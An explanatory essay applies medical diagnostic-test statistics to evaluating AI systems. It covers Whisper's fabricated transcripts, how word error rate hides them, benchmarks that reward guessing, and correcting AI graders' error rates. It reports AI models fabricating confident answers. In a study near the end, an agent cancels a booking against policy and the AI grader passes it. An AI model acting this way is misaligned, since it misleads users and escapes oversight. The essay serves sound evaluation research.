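Comparing clear-cut cases with healthy people makes a test look more accurate on average, but the size of the effect varies too much for a reader to correct a particular study's figures. The practice continues. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, a review of tests for blood clots, rates the risk of bias from patient selection as high or unclear in 36% of studies.

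### Spectrum effects and spectrum biases

Accuracy can differ between groups of patients without changing what a test result tells the doctor. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, follow earlier researchers in giving the two situations different names. A spectrum effect is any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. It becomes a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a result should shift the doctor's estimate. For a positive result,

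likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

and the odds of disease after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Negative results have a ratio of their own, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Elie and Coste used data on 1,781 women who had a smear test for cervical cancer. As the reference standard, doctors examined each woman's cervix under magnification and took a biopsy if they saw anything abnormal. Some of the women had come for routine screening, while others were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had looked abnormal.

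| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Women with cancer or precancerous changes | 70 | 285 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 12.32 | 2.34 |

Sensitivity was about 88% for all the women together, but this is a weighted average, and 80% of the ill women came from the referral clinic. A screening programme that relied on this figure would expect to miss about 12% of cases but would miss 30%.

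The difference in likelihood ratios makes this spectrum bias. At screening, 70 women had the disease and 1,250 did not. Multiplying the odds of 70 to 1,250 by the screening ratio of 12.32 gives a 41% chance of disease after a positive smear. A doctor who used the referral clinic's ratio of 2.34 instead would put the chance at 12%, and might not follow up a woman who needed it.

Specificity was 92% in women under 35 and 87% in older women. In Elie and Coste's statistical model, age affected sensitivity and specificity but had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios, so they class it as a spectrum effect without bias.

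The distinction is less sharp than it sounds. For any useful test, the two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so if either of those changes, at least one ratio must change too. "No spectrum bias" can therefore only mean that the ratios changed too little to detect or to matter. In the unadjusted figures, the likelihood ratio for a positive result was 11.66 in the younger women and 6.79 in the older ones. About 69% of positive results were right in both age groups, because the disease was more common among the older women, which happened to offset their lower ratio.

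Some of the difference between screening and the referral clinic came from how pathologists read the slides. In routine work they knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the slides without that information and settled disagreements together, specificity at the referral clinic rose from 60% to 77%. The model then no longer showed a spectrum bias between the two settings, but it now showed one for age. So accuracy may differ between settings because of how people carry out a test as well as who takes it.

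### Benchmarks as a mix of cases

A benchmark score is the same kind of weighted average. If the builders include each type of case in a share p, and the system's accuracy on that type is a, the score is the sum of p × a over all types. Accuracy in field use is the sum of q × a, where q is the share of each type among users' inputs. If accuracy within each type is the same in both places,

field accuracy − benchmark score = sum over types of (q − p) × a.

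A different mix of cases in real use creates a large gap from benchmark accuracy only if the system does much better on some types of case than on others. A system that is equally accurate on every type would score the same on any mix, which is one way to define robustness.

Benchmark builders change the mix of cases whenever they clean a dataset. They drop ambiguous questions, recordings with poor sound, and items on which annotators disagree. They have good reason to do this, since a wrong answer key makes a score meaningless. But the discarded items are usually harder than the rest, and users keep bringing cases like them.

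Medical researchers face the same choice with unreadable results. Pavlou and colleagues describe an analysis of heart scans in which calcium deposits made some blood vessels impossible to assess. Counting every unreadable result as an error gave an area under the curve of 0.93, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Other ways of handling these results, including leaving them out, gave between 0.96 and 0.99. Pavlou and colleagues recommend the stricter count, which they call "intention to diagnose", and a separate line in the table for unclear results.

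The stricter count suits AI systems even better. A radiologist who can't read a scan knows it and can order another test, but a speech recogniser given a bad recording usually returns a transcript anyway, and the user may have no sign that anything went wrong.

Medical AI often has the original form of spectrum bias. According to Pavlou and colleagues, developers typically begin by testing an algorithm on separate sets of ill and healthy patients for convenience. Those sets may contain few patients who have several illnesses at once or a condition that resembles the target disease.

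If a benchmark includes every type of case but in the wrong proportions, anyone who knows the users' mix can reweight the results to estimate accuracy in use. Reweighting can't account for a type the benchmark leaves out, because the benchmark didn't measure accuracy on it. Suppose a share w of users' inputs belongs to missing types, and accuracy on the other inputs is A. Accuracy in use could then be anything from (1 − w) × A, if the system gets every input of the missing types wrong, to (1 − w) × A + w, if it gets them all right. If A is 95% and w is 20%, the range is 76% to 96%.

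For rare errors, even a small gap in coverage can matter more than everything the benchmark measured. Imagine a recogniser that fabricates text in 0.1% of ordinary speech clips, and users whose clips are 5% silence, which the benchmark left out. The field fabrication rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5.1%. Zolkepli's finding that one version of Whisper produced words for 61.9% of room-noise clips would put it at about 3.2%, more than thirty times the measured rate. (He had switched off the retries in OpenAI's software, so the usual figure may be lower.)

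It also isn't obvious what the types should be. Doctors have agreed stages for most cancers, but there is no agreed list of the kinds of request people make of a chatbot. Developers often don't learn that a type matters until a system has failed on it.

### Whisper's fabrications in speakers with and without aphasia

In the AphasiaBank data from Koenecke and colleagues, Whisper fabricated text in 92 of 5,335 utterances by people with aphasia (1.7%) and in 95 of 7,805 by the control group (1.2%). Among speakers matched for age, gender, education and similar traits, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. These figures don't support the explanation that the fabrications were missed because OpenAI tested Whisper on fluent speakers and the problem mainly affects people with speech disorders.

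The overall rate would be between 1.2% and 1.7% for any mix of these two groups. A test on 1,000 utterances from the control group alone should have produced about 12 fabrications, enough for anyone counting them to notice. The mix of speakers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The mix of recordings may still have contributed. The control group spoke freely in interviews, with no detectable voice for about 15% of the time. Audiobook readers pause less, and people who build speech datasets often trim the silences. But Radford and colleagues had also tested Whisper on phone calls and meetings, and had seen complete hallucinations, though they didn't publish a count.

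The difference between the groups is real for the people concerned, but which group has the higher rate depends on the unit. People with aphasia spoke more slowly, averaging 12 words over 15.5 seconds per utterance, compared with 16 words over 7.8 seconds in the control group. These averages give the following approximate rates.

| Fabrications | People with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
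| Per 100 utterances | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Per hour of recording | 4.0 | 5.6 |

The control group had more fabrications per hour, but people with aphasia had nearly twice as many per word, which is closer to a measure of how much a person managed to say. After Koenecke and colleagues adjusted for pauses, number of words and the speaker's background, the odds of a fabrication were still about 44% higher for people with aphasia, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

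### Cases chosen because Whisper failed on them

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable fabrications in five other companies' services, but they checked those services only on the 187 utterances where Whisper had failed, which is an extreme case of spectrum bias.

A second system could fabricate text as often as Whisper, in 1.4% of utterances, but on unrelated ones. Among the 187 utterances, it would be expected to produce between two and three fabrications, with about a 7% chance of producing none. It would look almost perfect beside Whisper on this set, even though the two systems have the same overall fabrication rate.

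Chance is a less likely explanation when all five companies' services produced no fabrications. If all five had fabricated as often as Whisper, and on unrelated utterances, the probability of this result would be less than one in 500,000. The comparison is decent evidence that some of these services fabricated less often than Whisper on interviews like these. It is weak evidence about any one of them, and no evidence about a service that fails mostly on utterances Whisper transcribes well.

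A fair comparison would run every system on the same random sample and check all the transcripts. The researchers had part of the data for this, since they had run Google's service on all 13,140 utterances in April 2023, but they report its fabrications only for the 187. They identified suspicious transcripts by comparing two runs of the same system, and they had run the full set through Google's service only once.

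In a December 2023 retest of the 187 utterances to see whether Whisper had improved, only 12 still produced fabrications. A retest like this can mislead for a different reason. If a system's failures are partly random, it will do better on a second attempt at the cases it failed, even if nobody has changed it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Here, though, most of the failures were repeatable. The two spring runs produced 312 fabricated transcripts from 187 utterances, so 125 utterances failed both times and 62 failed only once. Of the 312 transcripts, 250 came from utterances that failed in both runs, so an utterance that failed in one run had about an 80% chance of failing in the other. If Whisper had stayed the same, at least 100 of the 125 utterances that failed twice should have failed again in December. Selection alone cannot explain a fall to 12, and Koenecke and colleagues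 think the likely cause was a set of updates to Whisper in late November.

The improvement may have been uneven. Of the 12 remaining failures, nine were among the 92 utterances from people with aphasia and three were among the 95 from the control group, but these numbers are too small to be sure.

The retest also does not show how often the updated Whisper fabricated text overall, because an update can fix old failures and introduce new ones. To check for new failures, the researchers reran 250 of the original utterances and found one fabrication that had not occurred in the spring. They call this a random sample, but 212 of the 250 utterances came from people with aphasia, who supplied only 41% of the full set.

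With that reservation, the weighted average gives a rough overall rate for December. The earlier failures made up 1.4% of all utterances, and 6.4% of them failed again. If 0.4% of the rest failed, the overall rate is 0.014 × 6.4% + 0.986 × 0.4%, or about 0.5%, roughly a third of the spring rate. About four fifths of these fabrications would be in utterances outside the 187. But one failure in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.2% for those utterances, so the overall rate may not have fallen at all. Similarly, developers who retest a chatbot on prompts it failed in the past learn whether they have fixed the known faults, but they need a fresh sample to learn how often it fails now.

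## Error scores that hide fabrication

Even a fair sample of users' inputs can give a misleading result if the score adds all kinds of errors together. Word error rate (WER), the standard score for speech recognition, does exactly this. A program lines up the transcript with the correct text, finds the smallest number of changes that turn one into the other, and computes

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct text.

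In one recording from Koenecke and colleagues, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's transcript began "Take the bread and add butter" and continued with an invented sentence, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

| Error | Words | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| "Take" for "pick", "add" for "peanut" | 2 | Substitutions |
| The invented sentence | 9 | Insertions |

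The WER is (2 + 0 + 9) / 6 = 183%. It can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words. When the researchers ran the same recording again, Whisper added 15 invented words about egg wash, for a WER of 283%.

When a speech recogniser's fabrication replaces speech instead of following it, the error score counts it as substitutions and deletions. One recogniser turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you", which counted as two substitutions and a deletion, the same as three ordinary mistakes.

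### How averaging dilutes a fabrication

A fabrication has a large effect on the WER of its own utterance, but published figures pool thousands of utterances. If a share f of utterances gain k invented words each, and the average utterance has n words, then

rise in WER = f × k / n.

In the AphasiaBank study, about 1.2% of the transcripts from the two spring runs contained a fabrication, and the average utterance had 14.4 words. At those rates, 1,000 utterances would contain 14,400 spoken words and about 12 fabrications by Whisper. If each fabrication added 20 words, the fabrications would add 240 words in total and raise WER by 1.7 percentage points. If each were as short as "Thank you for watching", WER would rise by 0.3 points.

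Whisper's published word error rates ranged from about 3% to 36% across datasets, so nobody would notice a rise of 1.7 percentage points. Two versions of the same model can differ by that much. On the CallHome telephone calls, Radford and colleagues report 15.8% for the original large model and 17.6% for Large V2.

A developer can also offset the rise by reducing other errors. The two imaginary systems below have the same WER on 1,000 utterances averaging 14.4 words.

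| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word errors | 1,440 | 1,200 |
| Invented words | 0 | 240 |
| Utterances with a fabrication | 0 | 12 |
| **WER** | **10%** | **10%** |

System B makes a sixth fewer ordinary errors, and for subtitles it might be the better choice. A hospital would probably prefer System A.

### Cleaning the text before scoring

Researchers usually clean both texts before computing WER, because otherwise "you're" and "you are" would count as different words. This step is called text normalisation. Radford and colleagues' rules delete anything in brackets, drop "um" and "hmm", expand contractions, convert British spellings to American ones and turn "ten thousand dollars" into "$10000". On several datasets, this lowered WER by up to half.

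Most of these rules are sensible, but Radford and colleagues wrote them after looking at Whisper's output, and they acknowledge that the rules might favour Whisper. They compared their rules with an independent set, and the two gave similar results on most datasets. But on two collections of telephone calls and one of newspaper text, their rules lowered Whisper's WER more than other models'.

Normalisation can hide some fabrications. If a recogniser transcribes silence as "[applause]", the bracket rule deletes the invented text before scoring. But the rule leaves invented sentences in place when they aren't in brackets, so it can't explain why the published scores gave no sign of sentences like the one about the mixing bowl.

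The choice of cleaning rules can change WER far more than fabrications do. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran six commercial services on 6,185 AphasiaBank recordings in October 2023 and scored the results at five levels of cleaning. For speakers with aphasia, removing filler words cut Whisper's average WER from 57% to 26%. Whisper scored better than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning but worse with the most extensive cleaning.

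Mei and colleagues also asked six people with aphasia which style of transcript they wanted. All six chose the cleanest, which leaves out repeated words and phrases. Their preference is a good reason to score transcripts this way, but applying the same rule to a recogniser's output can also delete the loops in which it repeats itself.

### Evidence on whether WER reveals fabrication

Frieske and Shi tested this by building models that were likely to fabricate. They trained a baseline on LibriSpeech audiobooks, then trained other versions with about 8% mismatched material, in which recordings were paired with unrelated transcripts. One version, in which every mismatched pair was different, became more prone to fabricate when they added a burst of noise to the start of a recording. Another version, trained with ten mismatched pairs repeated many times, tended to get stuck in loops.

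| Model | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.27% | 15.65% |
| Prone to fabricate | 8.47% | 19.80% |
| Prone to loops | 10.71% | 21.34% |

Frieske and Shi conclude that word error rate cannot distinguish models that fabricate from those that don't. That is slightly too strong, since the model prone to fabrication did score worse than the baseline. But a reader couldn't tell why from the table, and would rank that model above the one that looped.

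Barański and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial-grade models on difficult earnings calls. CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, had a WER of 41.1% and fabricated text in 21.4% of clips. Nvidia's Parakeet had a similar WER of 42.9% but fabricated text in 33.7% of clips. Across all seven models, a higher WER was loosely associated with more fabrication, so WER does provide some information about how often a model fabricates.

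Word error rate (WER) also carries some information about individual clips. Given one clip with a fabrication and one without, WER and most of the other measures tested give the clip with the fabrication the worse score 70% to 80% of the time. Some fabrications occurred in clips with a WER of only 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16. Fabrications might stand out more in easier recordings with few other errors.

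Counting insertions separately did little to reveal fabrication in Mei and colleagues' comparison of six transcription services. Whisper was the only service in which they found fabrications, yet its insertion rate was 5% for speakers with aphasia and 2% for the control group, the same as for Amazon, Microsoft and Rev AI. Its WER was joint lowest of the six for the control group and third lowest for speakers with aphasia. However, they only spot-checked the other services' transcripts, so those may contain undetected fabrications.

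One of their measures, relative information lost, did set Whisper apart. It estimates how loosely the words in a transcript depend on the words spoken. For speakers with aphasia, it was 0.34 for Whisper and between 0.18 and 0.24 for the other services. These speakers accounted for 53 of the 56 recordings with fabrications. The result is worth following up, but with nine measures and six services, one unusual figure could easily have a cause other than fabrication.

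### Other ways to score a transcript

The most direct replacement is a fabrication rate. Mei and colleagues found fabrications in 56 of their recordings, or at least 0.9%, while Koenecke and colleagues' earlier AphasiaBank study found them in 1.4% of utterances. The two rates are not comparable, because Mei and colleagues' recordings were several times longer and 35 of their 56 cases involved text in a foreign language, which Koenecke and colleagues had excluded.

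Other researchers count invented words. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) describes a rate that divides this count by the length of the correct transcript, and warns that long outputs can inflate it. In the mixing bowl example, the nine invented words are 150% of the six words spoken, but 60% of the 15 words in the model's transcript.

Atwany and colleagues report a fabrication rate alongside the word error rate, as well as the ratio of the two. The ratio can mislead, because a system can improve it by making more ordinary mistakes.

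Using recordings without speech avoids most arguments about what counts as a fabrication. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) uses such recordings to build a list of phrases Whisper tends to produce, which a program can remove from transcripts. Such lists could catch many fabrications in real speech too. In Barański and colleagues' data, each model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its fabrications on average. But these phrases included "thank you" and "okay", which people often say, so removing them could also delete real speech.

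**Measures of meaning** compare what the two texts are about. Frieske and Shi turn the transcript and the correct text into lists of numbers, o and r, and compute

cosine similarity = (o · r) / (|o| × |r|),

which is near 1 for texts with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. They also measure fluency by perplexity, (1 / P)^(1/n), where P is the probability that a language model gives to the n words of the transcript. Fluent text has low perplexity. They class a transcript as a fabrication if its WER is above 30%, its similarity below 0.2 and its perplexity below 200.

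This rule suits entirely invented transcripts. When Whisper adds an invented sentence to a correct one, the correct part would probably keep the similarity above 0.2. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) notes that researchers had mostly not verified whether such measures can distinguish fabrications from mishearings in spontaneous speech. On Barański and colleagues' clips, the best measure of meaning did only slightly better than WER, and perplexity did worse.

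**Severity grades** separate an invented "okay" from an invented diagnosis. Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small language model, grade every fabrication as minor, moderate or severe. It graded more than 25% as severe even for the models with the mildest fabrications, and more than 38% for three others. They ran the grading five times and used the majority grade. The runs mostly agreed, so the grader was consistent, but people might have graded the fabrications differently.

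The size of errors matters outside speech too. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times for a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. Three programs failed to run. Eight did about as well as middling entries from statisticians in a 2016 competition, while two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The model would score 85% on a test that checked only whether the programs ran. Right-or-wrong marking would not show how much the errors differed in size, though errors as large as these are easy to spot and newer models may avoid them.

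Mei and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a framework for auditing speech recognisers. They recommend that auditors:

- score transcripts at several levels of cleaning, and ask the people affected which they prefer
- report results for narrow groups of speakers, and account for pauses and background noise
- publish several measures, including a fabrication rate.

The average word error rate across the six services was 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper ranked third for speakers with the mildest type of aphasia and last for those with the most severe.

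The fabrication rate is the measure in the framework that would have mattered most for Whisper, but it also takes the most work, because people have to listen to recordings. Mei and colleagues used the automatic measures to narrow 6,185 recordings down to 1,198 for review. This method misses any fabrication in a transcript with unremarkable scores, so their fabrication rate of 0.9% is a minimum.

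### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

WER gives a recogniser no credit for leaving out a word it can't make out. An omission costs one deletion and a wrong word costs one substitution, so a guess with any chance of being right improves the expected score. Most tests of question answering have the same feature. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right,

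expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better however small p is.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that fabrication persists because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, which rewards guessing. They compare a Model A that admits when it doesn't know with a similar Model B that always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, and a fifth of B's guesses on the other 300 are right. B then scores 76% and A scores 70%, even though B gives 240 wrong answers and A gives none.

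| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 760 |
| Wrong | 0 | 240 |
| "I don't know" | 300 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **76%** |
| **Score if each wrong answer loses a point** | **700** | **520** |

A developer who picks the model with higher accuracy will choose B and its 240 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to the first stage of training, when a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They show that the model can also be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, and that it generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

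Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of making up an answer, but developers judge the result on tests that give no credit for saying so. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and HLE, that mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of these benchmarks because they think extra tests for fabrication would achieve little while the best-known rankings still rewarded guessing.

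The calculation is right, but it doesn't establish how much of today's fabrication comes from benchmark scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is a proof that every language model will fabricate on some possible inputs. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If ratings are a large part of the cause, models could keep fabricating even after every benchmark changed its scoring rules.

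### Penalties for wrong answers and the cost of abstaining

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses c points and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing pays only when p − c × (1 − p) is above 0, which means

p > c / (1 + c).

A penalty of one point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, three points above 75%, and nine points above 90%.

The main objection is that abstaining has costs too. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but nobody would want to use it. Someone trying to remember the name of a film would rather have a guess that is 40% likely to be right, since it takes seconds to check. If an unanswered question costs the user a points, the threshold falls to

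p > (c − a) / (1 + c).

With c = 3 and a = 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence instead of 75%. The right penalty depends on the use, since a question about a drug dose needs a much higher confidence threshold than one about a film title. A test that fixes one penalty for everybody will therefore suit some users badly.

Accuracy scoring counts "I don't know" as wrong, just as the strict count does with an unreadable heart scan. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and unanswered questions separately would let readers decide how heavily to weigh wrong answers against unanswered questions.

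Penalties also work only if a model can identify its doubtful answers. Some evidence suggests that models can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work in which larger models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

However, models' ordinary wording is a poor guide to whether their answers are right. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) records whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge. 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. These figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, so a user who ignored every hedged answer would reduce the error rate only to 40%.

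Some questions left out a detail the model needed, such as which person or place they were about. Models sometimes replied with a clarifying question. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 such answers included a stated assumption or any mention that something was missing.

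## Finding and counting rare errors

The surest way to measure a fabrication rate is to have people compare every output with its source. Few teams can do that for thousands of outputs, so teams check only the suspicious ones or have another AI system do the checking. Medical researchers have long used similar shortcuts and have measured how much they distort the results.

### Checking only some of the cases

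Doctors rarely take a biopsy from a patient whose scan looks normal, so a study based on ordinary care has biopsy results for many abnormal scans but few normal ones. The resulting error is called verification bias. Statisticians use the term partial verification when some patients never get the reference standard, which in this example is the biopsy.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an imaginary cancer screening study of 500 people.

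| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| People who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers among those biopsies | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the 115 people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so the five missed cancers represent 50 among everyone with a normal scan. Correcting for this lowers sensitivity to 67 / 117, or 57%, and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

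Real studies show changes just as large. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of SPECT, a heart scan, in which correcting for the bias lowered sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised specificity from 13% to 67%. The bias is also common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The best remedy is to offer everyone the reference standard. Doctors used to recommend a prostate biopsy mainly to men with a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) above about 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they knew little about cancers in men below that level. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, by Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, used data from a trial that recommended a biopsy to every cancer-free man after seven years. A PSA threshold of 4.1 caught only 20.5% of the cancers.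 The trial had excluded men who started with a PSA above 3, which probably lowered that figure, and about a third of the men never had a biopsy.

AI developers create the same bias when they review only the outputs that a filter or a user complaint has flagged. They learn how many of the flags are right, but nothing about unflagged errors. They can fix this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged outputs and scaling up the error count to all unflagged outputs. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) shows that this kind of weighting recovers the right figures if the researchers know what fraction they sampled.

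Suppose a filter flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm fabrications in 100 of them. They then check 490 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts, or one in 20, and find four more with fabrications. Each of the four stands for 20, so the estimated total is 100 + 80 = 180 transcripts, a rate of 1.8%. By that estimate, the filter caught 56% of the transcripts with fabrications.

The total depends heavily on the reviewers having found four errors. If they had happened to find two, it would be 140. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in their example. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified 10% of them was about as precise as a study of 100 people that verified everyone. The SPECT correction was steadier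 because doctors had found 32 missed cases, so a few more or fewer would have changed it little.

### Two standards of truth, or a faulty one

In differential verification, everyone gets a reference standard, but not everyone gets the same one. In the lung scan study described earlier, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans; 57 of them had an angiogram, and the other 74 had only the year of follow-up. Pavlou and colleagues report that the negative predictive value was 91% with the angiogram group alone and 96% with both groups. The investigators thought the true value was between the two, probably closer to 96%. Follow-up is the less strict standard because a small clot can dissolve unnoticed.

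Studies with differential verification tend to make tests look better. Lijmer and colleagues estimated a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 2.2 for them, and Rutjes and colleagues estimated 1.6, though the second estimate is also compatible with no effect. For partial verification, their estimates were 1.0 and 1.1. A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out bias, because partial verification raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and the two changes can cancel out in the ratio.

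If an AI team's reviewers listen to the audio for flagged transcripts but only read the others, they apply two different standards, because reading often misses fabricated text that sounds fluent. Nabla, a medical transcription company, erased its recordings, so doctors could check the transcripts only by reading them, which is the weaker standard.

Even a single standard applied to everybody can be wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers compared chest scans with a laboratory swab test and calculated a specificity of 25% for the scans. The swab test missed some early infections, and the study counted a positive scan in those patients as a false alarm. According to Pavlou and colleagues, a faulty standard makes a test look worse if the two make unrelated mistakes, and better if they tend to make the same ones.

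Shared mistakes are the bigger worry with automated graders, which are usually language models that mark other systems' outputs. A grader trained on similar text to the system it marks may have learned the same falsehoods. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked for this by comparing a grader's errors on recommendations from its own maker's model with its errors on those from three other models. The average bias was almost identical, so there was no sign that the grader favoured its maker's model.

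That study had another problem, which its authors disclose. The form on which people recorded the correct answers also showed the grader's verdict, which may have biased their answers towards it. Medical researchers call this diagnostic review bias. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a 1975 study that compared an ultrasound test for leg clots with X-ray images of the veins. The study gave no indication that the people reading the X-rays were unaware of the ultrasound results. If they knew the ultrasound was positive, they might have looked harder for a clot. An easy remedy is to hide the test's result until the person deciding the correct answer has recorded it.

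### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

If a team knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the rate the grader reports. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. A test misses some ill people and wrongly flags some healthy ones, so

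observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Take a grader that catches 90% of fabrications and clears 99% of good outputs, and suppose 1.4% of outputs contain a fabrication. The grader will report 0.90 × 1.4% + 0.01 × 98.6%, or about 2.2%. Roughly 44% of its flags are false alarms. The correction recovers the truth:

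(0.02246 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01246 / 0.89 = 1.4%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI graders and shows that uncorrected estimates can be too high or too low. This grader overstates the error rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it above that.

When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the grader's specificity. The table shows how the result changes if the true specificity is 99% but the team's estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

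| Specificity used in the correction | Result when the true rate is 1.4% | Result when the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 1.29% | −0.10% |
| 99.0% | 1.40% | 0.01% |
| 99.1% | 1.51% | 0.12% |

The mistake hardly matters when the error rate is 1.4%, but when the rate is one in 10,000, the estimate is either impossible or twelve times too high. The grader raises about 100 false alarms in 10,000 outputs that contain only one real fabrication, so even a small change in the number of false alarms affects the estimate more than the fabrication does. To know the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 3.8 million good outputs by hand. Looking for the fabrications directly would take far fewer checks.

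Teams have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty this adds. For an error rate r, it is

variance of r ≈ [o(1 − o) / n + (1 − r)² × spec(1 − spec) / g + r² × sens(1 − sens) / b] / (sens + spec − 1)²,

where o is the observed rate, n is the number of outputs the grader marked, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad outputs that people checked. If people checked 500 good outputs and 50 bad ones, the 95% interval around 1.4% would run from about 0.4% to 2.4%, however many outputs the grader marked. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from specificity, so a team studying rare errors should spend most of its checking time on good outputs, which feels like the wrong way round.

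Recent studies have run into these limits. One part of *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from three hand-labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer reviewers' comments were similar, with a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. This convention is reasonable, but such a zero means only that the true rate can't be distinguished from zero with this grader.

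A poor grader can make the corrected error rate unreliable even when errors are common. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. The correction divides by this value, so a value of 0.05 multiplies any mistake in the observed rate by 20.

### Failures that graders don't see

The correction also assumes that a grader catches errors equally well everywhere. But a grader's sensitivity is an average over types of error, just as a medical test's is an average over forms of a disease. A grader can catch nearly all wrong dates but almost no errors of another type. Two studies from 2026 found such gaps.

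In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated customer service requests for an airline and a shop. The agents were able to change the customer database, and a written policy set out when they were allowed to. In one case, the agent cancelled a booking against the policy. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the AI grader passed it.

People who labelled 120 of the cases confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The grader passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup, and giving it the policy did not help. A stronger model passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also marked as failures most of the cases that the agents had handled correctly. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the database changed with whether it should have. However, the information about whether it should have changed came from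 the benchmark's answer key, which a company serving real customers doesn't have.

When the grader marked the same case twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Consistency is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that a grader is accurate, because a grader can miss the same failures every time.

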